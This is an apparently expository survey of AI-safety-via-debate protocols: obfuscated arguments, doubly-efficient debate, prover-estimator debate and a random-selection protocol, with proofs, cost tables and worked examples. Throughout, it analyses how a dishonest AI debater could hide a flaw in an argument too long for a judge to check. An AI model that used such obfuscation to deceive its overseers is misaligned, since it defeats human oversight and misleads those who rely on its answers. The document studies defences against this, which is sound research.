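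The post concludes that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such a search can succeed when the argument is small compared with the computation available for training. Barnes and Christiano say that polynomial-time debaters can essentially settle only problems in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the algorithm checking the certificate may use randomness. They had hoped that debate could settle problems in PSPACE or NEXP.

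Random search also works for large arguments that remain correct unless many steps are wrong. If a false conclusion requires errors in at least a tenth of the steps, 50 random checks will find one more than 99% of the time. But in a fragile argument, one wrong step can change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a conclusion that depends on a majority of 50 out of 99 papers, which changes if any one of the 50 is wrong. Later protocols use this distinction, and the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct.

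### Why cross-examination does not find the flaw

Cross-examination catches liars who shift the meaning of a claim, but an obfuscated argument can be precise. Bob can ask ten isolated copies of Alice whether a certain interval contains a factor of RSA-2048, and all ten can consistently say no. For almost every interval, that answer is true.

A bounded Bob may be able to predict any single answer that Alice's copies would give, but he can't search 2^200 cells for the faulty one. In the factoring example, the answers are especially easy to predict because Alice always says no, but it is hard to find the interval where "no" is wrong.

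It also doesn't help that the two debaters are copies of each other and share all their knowledge, because in this case Alice doesn't know where the flaw is. If she did, Bob would know too and could go straight to it.

Bob can't settle the question by asking a copy of Alice whether she believes the number is prime, because the copy knows which side it is defending and can keep saying yes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a modified protocol in which Bob tests a copy on similar problems whose answers he planted, but he can't create suitable tests for every problem.

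### Might such arguments be rare in training?

One reply is that debaters may seldom be able to build obfuscated arguments about the questions that matter. The evidence from 2020 does not rule this out. Barnes told Filan that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can build such arguments, though after writing and reviewing a number of them, the team judged that a debater could become good at it with practice. She thought a judge might notice something odd about a mechanics argument that avoided a simpler appeal to energy, but said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

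In a comment on the 2024 post, Barnes suggested showing that obfuscated arguments are possible only in circumstances that people can recognise. The liar has to spread the chance of error over many claims, which is easy with factors but may be hard in other cases. She proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing and seeing whether something prevents it. She also thought it might be hard to build a large lie that didn't soon contradict itself.

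Irving replied that weak versions of the problem are probably common. For example, if the task is to find the best item of some kind, Alice can offer the best she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most of these cases, Bob can find the better item if given more computing time. One can run the debate twice, giving the extra time to a different side each time, and see whether the winner changes.

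This test fails for factoring because partial effort gives Bob almost nothing to show until he finds a factor. Irving said one would have to show that such wide gaps occur only alongside extra structure the debaters can exploit.

The reply needs evidence that debaters under strong pressure to win still can't build obfuscated arguments, or a reliable way to recognise the questions on which they can. Finding that these arguments are rare in debates between systems with little training would not be enough. Training rewards whatever wins, so a debater that discovers a way to build them will use it wherever it works.

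### Does debate only need to draw out what the debaters know?

Another reply is that debate only needs to get AI systems to report what they already know, not to discover every truth. For example, a system that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should tell people what those consequences are. On this view, it doesn't matter that a debate fails to reveal the factors of RSA-2048, since neither debater knows them.

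But both debaters know that the number is composite, and Alice's argument may prevent the judge from learning even that. In the other examples, the debaters likewise know that a string passes the test, or that the total is 1,000, but not which part of the opposing argument is false. The reply would therefore have to show that a system that knows an answer can also defend it in steps a judge can check, and can refute the arguments against it.

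Barnes and Christiano think human experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. They argue that much of what an expert knows comes from experience with many cases, and that an AI system may likewise rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training.

In principle, a halving debate could test such a rule. One debater would state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, and the other would challenge one of these claims. But as Barnes explained to Filan, an efficient system will keep the rule without storing how it performed on each example, so neither debater could tell which half to challenge.

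The honest debater may sometimes have an argument that fits its own concepts well enough for it to spot any error quickly. But unless it can convince the judge of this, the judge can't tell whether the opponent found no flaw because none exists or because the flaw is too hard to find. Barnes told Filan that the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". She expected knowledge learned from patterns in data to need a separate method, which would let people check what a system had generalised from its training data without making the debaters argue for it step by step.

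## Proofs for polynomial-time debaters who write out the whole argument

An obfuscated argument succeeds because it is too long for Bob to check every step. If Alice had to write out her whole argument at a feasible length, he could check all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that under this restriction an honest debater needs only polynomial time to beat any liar, even one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, the judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the argument is.

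### The definition and its three costs

The debate is about the result of a computation that can query an oracle, a black box that stands for human judgement. The computation can be a program or a plan in ordinary language, such as going through a contract and asking whether each clause is acceptable. The judge is still an algorithm that applies the rules of the debate, but it consults the oracle by asking a real person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that such proofs treat people's answers as correct by definition.

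The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say. They can do this any number of times, and they may lie about their predictions. During training, people spend time only when the judge asks a question. After training, the two systems still debate, but nobody consults a person, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

A debate protocol has three costs:

- the time that an honest debater needs
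- the time that the judge needs
- the number of questions that the judge puts to people

The protocol decides a problem if the honest debater wins more than half the time, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". When the answer is "yes", an honest Alice must win with probability at least c > 1/2 against every Bob. When the answer is "no", an honest Bob must keep every Alice's probability of winning to at most s < 1/2. The debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work, ideally with a fixed number of human judgements.

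Only the honest debater has a time limit. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain that without this limit, a protocol could count as a success even if the honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no language model can do. They put no limit on the dishonest debater because they wanted to capture in their theorems the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

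Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. These theorems don't assume equal ability, because an honest debater that can carry out the computation itself wins even against a much stronger opponent. The objection about truthfulness is stronger, because the theorems show only that a winning honest strategy exists. If training produces a Bob who overlooks mistakes or keeps quiet about them, Alice can get away with a false claim.

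### Halving a computation that both debaters can run

The first protocol applies the halving debate from the PSPACE proof to a computation that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. If the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks a person.

An honest Alice runs the computation once. In each round, an honest Bob runs both halves of the disputed stretch, starting from the states Alice gave, and sees which half is wrong. The stretch halves each round, so he runs about 2T steps in all. Each debater needs time proportional to T log T, where the log factor comes from keeping track of the position in memory. The judge reads about log T states of S bits each, so its time is proportional to S log T.

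In the PSPACE proof, T could be 2^100, and only an unbounded Bob could tell which half was false. Here T is polynomial, so Bob can run the computation himself. Alice gains nothing from extra computing power, because Bob only has to compare her false state with the correct one, however she chose it.

### Writing out the computation and naming one step

In the second protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation transcript, one bit for each step, ending in "yes". Bob names a step he says is wrong. The judge reads that bit and the earlier bits it depends on, and checks the step, asking a person if necessary. An honest Bob finds a wrong step by running the computation himself and comparing his transcript with Alice's.

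This protocol is a small version of the NEXP debate about a faulty cell, with a table short enough for Alice to write down. It doesn't question isolated copies, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify it as cross-examination because their definition also allows the judge to read only selected parts of the debate.

The judge has to know which earlier bits the disputed step depends on. In the paper, Bob names them, and a dishonest Bob might name the wrong ones. A standard remedy is to use a machine that accesses its memory in an order fixed in advance, so the judge can work out which bits the step depends on from the step number.

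An honest debater again needs time proportional to T log T. If a question to the oracle is at most l bits long, the judge needs time proportional to l log T, because it may have to read l bits at addresses of log T bits each. The judge's time no longer depends on the memory S.

Suppose a plan for checking a draft contract takes T = 2^20 steps, about a million, and uses S = 10,000 bits of memory. It puts 400 questions to people, one for each clause, and each question has l = 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

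| | Halving | Naming a step |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes | 20 states, or 200,000 bits | about a million bits |
| The judge reads | about 200,000 bits | about 42,000 bits, mostly addresses |
| Questions to people | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Work for an honest debater | about 20 million operations | about 20 million operations |

If each question takes five minutes, a person who answered all 400 would need 33 hours. In either debate, a person spends at most five minutes, even if the contract is ten times as long. If the plan needed a million bits of memory, the judge would read 20 million bits in the halving debate but still only about 42,000 when Bob names a step.

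The person sees only the 250 characters of one question. Whether a clause is acceptable may depend on a definition forty pages earlier, so the plan has to include steps that find that definition and put it in the question. Bob can challenge those steps.

### When people disagree about a step

So far the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question. People may not, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model human judgement as asking a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of being answered "yes".

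One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. If three quarters of people would call a particular study flawed, both "flawed" and "not flawed" are possible answers, and Bob could not point to either as a mistake.

This breaks the simple protocol because Alice can write down whichever answer suits her. Suppose people would call each of 20 studies flawed half the time, and ten of the studies contradict Alice's conclusion. She could exclude exactly those ten. Each decision would look reasonable, although random answers would produce that selection only about once in a million reviews.

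The stochastic protocol therefore makes Alice state probabilities and takes the choice of answers out of her hands. For each step of the computation:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Isolated copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. If the sum is 1 or more, the debaters subtract 1.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
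4. Bob can stop the debate and claim that p is wrong. The judge then asks many people the question and compares the share who say "yes" with p. If the two are close, Alice wins the debate. Otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit decides it.

Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.75 that people would call a study flawed, and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.71. These add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. As long as one number is truly random and the other copy hasn't seen it, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other debater does. The copies must be isolated because a debater who saw the other number first could choose its own to get the answer it wanted.

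### Small errors that add up

Alice can still shade each probability slightly, by too little for the judge to detect. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each may be enough to change the outcome. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the computation M. Write M^O for M run with the oracle O. Then M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

max over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

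where x is the question under debate and z is a question to the oracle. If K is 5, for example, changing every answer's probability by at most 1% changes the probability of the final result by less than 5%.

The 2024 version contrasts the average of many answers with their parity (whether the number of "yes" answers is odd). Suppose 1,000 people would all say "no", but each answer has a 0.1% chance of coming out as "yes". A computation that reports one randomly chosen person's answer is then wrong 0.1% of the time, so its K can be about 1. One that reports the parity is wrong about 43% of the time, so its K is at least 430.

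The proof treats Alice's shaded probabilities as the answers of a slightly different oracle. If Bob and the judge catch every error larger than 1/d, this oracle differs from the true one by less than 1/d, and the debate produces the same bits as M would with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, so the shading changes the probability of the final result by less than K/d, or 1/150. M itself may give the wrong result up to a third of the time, and the debaters and the judge sometimes misjudge probabilities because they estimate them from samples. Even with these errors, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%.

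The costs now depend on K:

| | Fixed answers | Varying answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | T log T | K² T log T |
| Judge's time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Questions to people | constant | K² |

The protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. In their conclusion, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a constant amount of human judgement can verify arbitrary polynomial-time computations. For varying answers, this holds only when K stays constant as the computation grows.

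In the 2024 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that estimates of human judgement always contain small errors, and that there is little point in accurately computing a result that such errors can overturn. This is convincing for parity, but it causes trouble for their own motivating example, which is training models to write contracts in which every passage is correct. They mention companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas.

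Suppose a contract passes only if people approve all 400 clauses. If everyone would approve every clause, the contract always passes. If the chance of approval falls to 99.9% for each clause, the contract's chance of passing falls to 67%. A drop of 0.1 percentage points per clause has caused a drop of 33 points in the result, so K is at least 330. K² is then more than 100,000, while checking every clause once takes only 400 judgements. If people largely agree about each clause, asking 25 people about each one and taking the majority answer brings K down to about 4. So the condition can often be met, but the plan has to be designed for it.

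### How many people a constant number is

The theorem's constants are very large. When Bob stops the debate, the judge asks 192 · d² · ln 100 people, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and 320 million for K = 4. This number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but if a plan is short enough to check in full with fewer judgements, checking it in full takes less work than the debate.

The proof seems to require millions of answers mostly because its constants aren't optimized. Asking roughly 230 people is enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1 with 98% confidence. With a tighter proof, a computation with a small K might need hundreds or thousands of answers instead of millions.

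The debaters must also be precise. For K = 1, the honest Alice in the proof states each probability to within 1/1,200. If she were predicting the share of people who would call a study flawed, for example, she would need to be accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate human judgement, and they ask whether roughly correct predictions would be enough.

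*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* is a computer-checked proof of the stochastic theorem, written in the proof language Lean 4. It covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of oracle queries, but not memory use or the rest of the running time. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it doesn't check the step in which two copies produce a random number together. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean.

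Irving (2023) announced the proof on a Lean discussion forum in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The formal proof makes a logical error in the central argument very unlikely, but it can't show that trained systems meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Proposed plans that come with an argument

In the protocols so far, both debaters start with instructions to follow. An AI system may instead have to come up with a solution and justify it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case with NP^O and MA^O, versions of NP and MA in which the checker can consult the oracle.

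MA^O allows random checks and varying answers from the oracle, so a valid certificate only has to pass more than two thirds of the time. When the answer is "no", every certificate must pass less than a third of the time.

The debate needs only one extra statement, a certificate that Alice writes down first, such as a plan and an argument that it will work. She and Bob then use one of the protocols above to debate whether the checker would accept it. In the caffeine example, Alice now proposes the plan for the review, which the researcher supplied before. She justifies each part of the plan and carries it out, and Bob can challenge any step of the justification or the work.

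The debate takes essentially the same resources as before, not counting the work of finding the certificate. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has one. If a good plan exists but she can't find it, or can't find the argument for it, the theorem doesn't help her. Bob's guarantee is stronger because if the answer is "no", every certificate is bad, and he can win by running the checker on whichever one Alice writes down.

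The rules exclude Alice's argument that RSA-2048 is prime, from the factoring example in obfuscated arguments. She would have to rule out about 10^308 possible factors one at a time to write it out in full, so she can't submit it. An honest debater can write out the run of a fast primality test, and an opponent who disputes it must name a wrong step rather than just say that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

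### The price of writing everything out

Without a limit on the debaters' computation, debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP. Doubly-efficient debate covers only problems whose solutions have a polynomial-length argument that people could check in full given enough time. With human judgement added as an oracle, the theorems for doubly-efficient debate reach MA, the limit Barnes and Christiano had expected for polynomial-time debaters, but don't go beyond it.

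Bob therefore does not enlarge the class of problems that debate can decide, because a polynomial-time judge with access to the oracle can, by definition, check a certificate for a problem in NP^O or MA^O without him. He does save the judge time. In the contract example, he saves 399 of the 400 human judgements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which analyses the stochastic protocol, accordingly describes its benefit as extending oversight to computations that the judge could not feasibly perform.

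Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that problems in NP^O and MA^O are the most important for oversight, because they include the case where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired effect. It makes sense to insist on such an argument, because if nobody could confirm that a plan is safe even with unlimited patience, people who approve it are trusting the system's claim that it is. It may be right to reject a high-stakes plan that can't be confirmed.

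But some correct answers will fail this requirement. The same paper notes that a very powerful system might solve a problem in polynomial time by a method that can't be written out at a feasible length in a form humans can check.

Even when a full argument exists, it can be far longer than the part anyone disputes. In the example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Bob can keep the debate to 2,000 steps if he can name the false step, but doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out all one million steps.

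*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a later paper by the same three researchers and three others, calls having to write out the whole argument "a significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the parts in dispute. The paper gives the example of one AI system writing software and another reviewing it. In doubly-efficient debate, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In recursive debate, it could wait until the reviewer criticized a particular function and explain only that function.

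The extra writing takes computing time, not human time, so a million routine steps may be acceptable for a contract or for software that controls a medical device, where someone might want full documentation anyway. Writing out the whole argument is a much bigger problem if the system found its answer by a learned shortcut and has no detailed justification to write down. A system allowed to give only answers it can document in full would then be less capable than one trained with no safety measures, which Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

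## Proofs for bounded debaters who split a claim into parts

Two later protocols let Alice expand only the disputed parts of her argument. They deal with obfuscated arguments by giving Bob an easier task than finding the false part. In prover-estimator debate, he states how likely each part is to be true. In a protocol from October 2026, he picks a part at random, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument. Both protocols work against any false claim, but Alice can defend a true claim only if her argument would still hold with a few errors.

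### The rules of prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. The protocol covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that people could check in full, given enough time. Before the debate, everyone accepts a rule for combining the parts of a claim, such as "the claim is true if most of its parts are". The debate then has d rounds:

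1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim under debate into q parts.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false parts. These also determine his probability for each single part.
4. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That part becomes the claim under debate, and the players go back to step 2. After the last round, human judgement decides whether the remaining part is true.

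Whenever Alice splits a claim, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities makes each part true or false, and the rule turns the results into a verdict on the claim. Alice's reward is

stake × a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim and v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The number a is 1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

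Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.2 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.8 of the stake if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.2 of it if the verdict is "false". If Bob's new probabilities still imply 0.2, her gains and losses cancel out on average. Alice profits only if she can predict which way his estimates will move or, after the last round, which way they differ from human judgement.

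Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. The stakes then rise by a fixed factor each round. When the debate reaches human judgement, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence, so Alice can't invent different evidence for each path through the argument.

In the halving debate, Alice could win with a false claim if Bob picked the wrong half. Here she has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and an error in her own argument doesn't help her do that if neither of them can locate it.

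### How far errors in the parts can move the conclusion

Suppose a drug counts as effective if at least 50 of 99 studies are sound and support it, and 66 meet that standard. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, because 16 errors would still leave 50.

Now suppose a liar wants the conclusion to be wrong as often as possible while each study is wrong at most 1% of the time. The best method is to leave every study alone in most cases and occasionally falsify 17 of the 66 together, chosen at random. Each study is wrong in about a quarter of the cases with falsified studies, so the liar can do this in 3.9% of all cases without exceeding the 1% limit. The conclusion is then wrong about four times as often as any single study.

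This ratio, 66/17, is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument, written ρ. For a very large collection with exactly two thirds in favour, ρ is 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study overturns the majority. If a liar falsifies one of those 50 at random in half of all cases, each of them is wrong 1% of the time and the conclusion is wrong 50% of the time, so ρ is 50.

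| Studies in favour, out of 99 | Wrong studies needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

The general definition of ρ applies to any rule. A set of parts is a sensitive block if flipping the truth value of every part in it would change the conclusion. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w_B ≥ 0, chosen so that the blocks containing any given part have a total weight of at most 1. ρ is the largest possible total weight of all the blocks under this limit. The weight w_B represents how often the liar falsifies exactly the parts in B, divided by the error rate allowed for each part.

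An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has an error rate of at most ε, the conclusion has an error rate of at most ρε. The paper proves that this is equivalent to having fractional block sensitivity of at most ρ.

### The corrected definition of stability

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability that an earlier preprint used for its main theorem. The earlier definition limited the error in the probability of each part given any possible results for the parts before it, and required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than that limit.

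Errors that obey such a limit are nearly independent. If each of the 66 studies has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the others, the chance that 17 are wrong together is less than one in a billion billion, so the argument looks extremely stable. But Bob doesn't have to keep his errors independent. He can put about 96% of the probability on the correct results and the rest on combinations in which 17 studies fail together. His estimates are then off by about 1% for each study and about 4% for the conclusion.

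The corrected definition limits only the overall error in each part's probability, so it covers errors that occur together. Under the old definition, Alice could expect an error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in a part. Now it can be up to ρ times as large, and ρ is at least 1 whenever some change in the parts would change the conclusion. The corrected protocol raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round to compensate.

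### Completeness

Suppose ρ is 4, the claim is true, and Bob gives it a probability of 0.2, so his error is 0.8. If his probabilities for the parts imply a much higher probability for the claim, Alice immediately collects a reward for saying that 0.2 was too low. If they also imply 0.2, stability guarantees that his estimate for at least one part is off by at least 0.8/4 = 0.2. Alice picks that part. The error she can exploit is now a quarter as large, but the stake is four times as high, so she loses nothing by waiting. Human judgement eventually exposes any remaining error.

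If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, Bob could spread the same error of 0.8 over 50 studies, an error of 0.016 in each. A fourfold stake would then recover less than a tenth of what Alice had lost in the previous round. Alice would be right, but Bob could lie about the main claim and then be nearly truthful about its parts, with almost no penalty.

The proof adds up these gains and losses. Number the rounds from d down to 1, with a stake of 1/ρ^k in round k and a stake of 1 when human judgement decides. Let e_k be the size of Bob's error about the claim in round k, and e₀ his error about the last part. Compared with being honest, Bob gains at most:

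- e_d/ρ^(d+1) from the starting reward
- (ρ·e_(k−1) − e_k)/ρ^k in round k
- −e₀ when human judgement decides

The errors from the middle of the debate cancel, which leaves −(1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1))·e_d. This is never positive, so Bob can't gain by lying, and Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1).

This requires every split to be ρ-stable and Alice to know the right answer to every part she raises. Irving stressed the second requirement in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post explaining the method to a wider audience. Without it, one could encode any problem in polynomials, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE, and get plenty of independent evidence for every claim. The argument would be stable, but Alice could not answer the questions it raised.

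### Soundness

In her obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice splits the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob says that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 0.999 probability of being true. Alice picks an interval and says that this probability is too low. If the interval contains no factor, which happens 99.9% of the time, she gains 0.001 of the stake. Otherwise, she loses 0.999 of it. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob does not know where the factor is.

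Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't tell them from the truth. Each test she could run takes as input a question, a set of truth values for its parts, and Bob's stated probabilities. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every such test gives almost the same average result for the true values as for values drawn from his distribution.

The proof constructs this Bob with a procedure that repeatedly corrects his probabilities. He starts by giving every combination of truth values the same probability. As long as Alice has a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to make that test less successful. This is a form of gradient descent, and a standard theorem limits the number of adjustments needed before no test works.

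Bob can then hold Alice's average reward down to

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as Bob's computing budget allows. The first term is the starting reward, which depends on whether her answer agrees with his first estimate. Everything she can win in the later rounds is in η. This bound holds whether or not her splits are stable and whether or not anyone can answer the parts. Instability can therefore cost an honest Alice the debate, but it doesn't help her defend a false claim.

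The bound holds on average over a distribution of questions. Bob may be badly wrong about a particular question, as long as Alice can't find enough such questions in advance to benefit from them.

### How much computation Bob needs

In the proof, Bob is a circuit that can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. For questions of n bits, its size is proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

The exponential factor arises because Bob assigns a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of truth values. The paper therefore treats q as a small constant. For the 99 drug studies, 2^(3q) is about 10^89, so this Bob could not take part in that debate.

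Even small debates need very large circuits by this formula. Suppose Alice always splits a claim into three parts, says that all three are true, and needs two of them. Then ρ is 1.5. With five rounds, a 1,000-bit question and an η of 2% of the honest reward, the circuit has about 12 trillion gates, leaving out the constant, while the whole tree of claims has only 243 final parts. With d rounds, the circuit grows roughly like ρ^(2d), or 2.25^d, and the tree grows like 3^d, so the circuit eventually becomes smaller than the tree, but only after both are astronomically large.

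Brown-Cohen and Irving say Bob needs computation comparable to Alice's. The theorem supports this only in the sense that his computation is polynomial in hers when q is fixed and the number of rounds is at most proportional to log n. A trained Bob might need far less than this upper bound. The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find him, because each adjustment compares his probabilities with the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute.

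The theorem also doesn't cover cases where Alice knows things that Bob can't find out. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the two have access to the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of one model. He said the protection would fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

### Alice commits first

Bob's circuit depends on Alice's strategy, so Alice's strategy has to be fixed first. Game theorists call the outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to the strategy that does best when the follower plays the best response to it.

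Suppose Alice has a stable argument on all but a fraction ε of questions, and knows the answers to its parts on all but a fraction ε. If she is honest, her average reward is at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, a good Bob limits her average to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. At a Stackelberg equilibrium she must do about as well as she would by being honest, which according to the proof puts γ below 5ε. With ε at 1%, she gets fewer than 5% of the questions wrong. Her average reward also indicates whether training has worked, if Bob is close to his best response. If she scores below the honest level, she is giving wrong answers or has no stable arguments for the right ones.

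The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, to approach this equilibrium in training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails* with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about long texts. They updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, but its probabilities didn't steadily improve, and the prover's average reward stayed around or below zero. The prover also often produced parts that had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the protocol, and their estimator learned from labelled truth values, not from the protocol's own reward. Their result doesn't show whether larger models would learn to play the equilibrium.

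### Picking a part at random

Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a much simpler task in October 2026. Alice now states a truth value for every part, and Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on them. In each of the d rounds:

1. Alice splits the claim into q parts and says which are true. She loses if the agreed rule, applied to these values, doesn't give the answer she is defending.
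2. Bob computes the sensitivity of the split at these values. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the next round.

After the last round, human judgement decides whether Alice's statement about the remaining part is right. The agreed rule may also reject splits that people can't easily verify, in which case Alice loses immediately.

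Bob gives each part i a weight t_i ≥ 0 and picks a part with probability proportional to its weight. He chooses the weights to make their total as small as possible while giving every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1. By linear programming duality, this smallest total equals the fractional block sensitivity. In the drug example, each of the 66 studies that Alice counts in favour gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get 0, so the total is 66/17.

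Suppose Alice's claim is false, and let B be the set of parts she is wrong about. The rule gives the right answer when all the parts are right, so correcting every part in B would change the conclusion from her false answer to the true one. B is therefore a sensitive block and has a weight of at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a part in B with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round.

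Over d rounds, the chance that every pick lands on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, and in that case human judgement goes against Alice. A single debate may miss the lie, but an honest Alice never loses, so Bob needs to win only one of many repetitions. If every claim rests on 99 parts and ρ is 4, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Final parts in the whole tree | Debates for one catch on average, at most | Debates for a 99% chance of a catch |
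|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 17 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 293 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 | 4,714 |

In general, about ρ^d debates replace q^d checks. The number of rounds d is usually proportional to log n, so both counts are polynomial in n. With d = log₂(n) rounds, 4^d is n² and 99^d is about n^6.6. The protocol lowers the exponent of n, but it doesn't make problems tractable if their full arguments are exponentially long.

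Bob can also prove a sensitivity objection to the judge by listing sensitive blocks with weights that add up to more than ρ. He needs at most q blocks. Against a majority of 50 out of 99 studies, he can point out that changing any one of the 50 would overturn the result. Finding the weights can be hard for a complicated rule, because q parts can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks, but for a majority they follow from symmetry.

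### What the simpler protocol gains

The guarantee now holds for every question, however rare. If Alice gives a false answer, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her in each debate about that question.

Neither player has to know the other's strategy. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob, and Bob's odds of catching a lie hold against every Alice. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. For Bob this is only approximately true, and only over many repetitions. In a single debate, a Bob who knew that Alice always hides her lie in part 7 would do better to pick part 7. After enough repetitions, though, he almost always catches her anyway, so knowing this would help him little. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable for such an equilibrium than for one in which Bob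 has to keep adapting to Alice.

Alice still needs to find a suitable split in every round and answer all q parts correctly. Bob needs much less knowledge than in the PSPACE debate, where he had to find the false half himself.

### Why black-box questions cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if the players can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. For this lower bound, they treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the entire tree of claims from the start and can talk to Alice without limit. The only restriction is that the checker can put at most m questions to human judgement, and Bob's own predictions of what people would say count towards m. The final parts of the tree must all be different questions, since otherwise one answer might settle many of them.

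The proof hides a lie where the checker is unlikely to look. Suppose 66 of the 99 studies support the drug. In a second world, 17 of those 66, chosen at random, are flawed, and Alice argues exactly as before. Only 49 studies then support the drug, so the majority claim is false. Each question about a study has at most a 17/66 chance of reaching a flawed one, so m questions reach one with probability at most 17m/66, which is m/ρ. That probability is averaged over all choices of the 17 studies, so the bound holds for at least one specific choice. The checker can't tell the two worlds apart until it asks about one of those 17 studies.

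For other rules, the proof picks a sensitive block at random, using the weights w_B from the definition of ρ. Each part is in that block with probability at most 1/ρ. For a tree with several levels, the proof picks a block of parts at the top, then a block of smaller parts within each of those that would overturn it, and so on to the bottom. Each level divides the chance of detection by at least ρ, so after d levels the checker detects a difference with probability at most m/ρ^d.

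A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds therefore needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d

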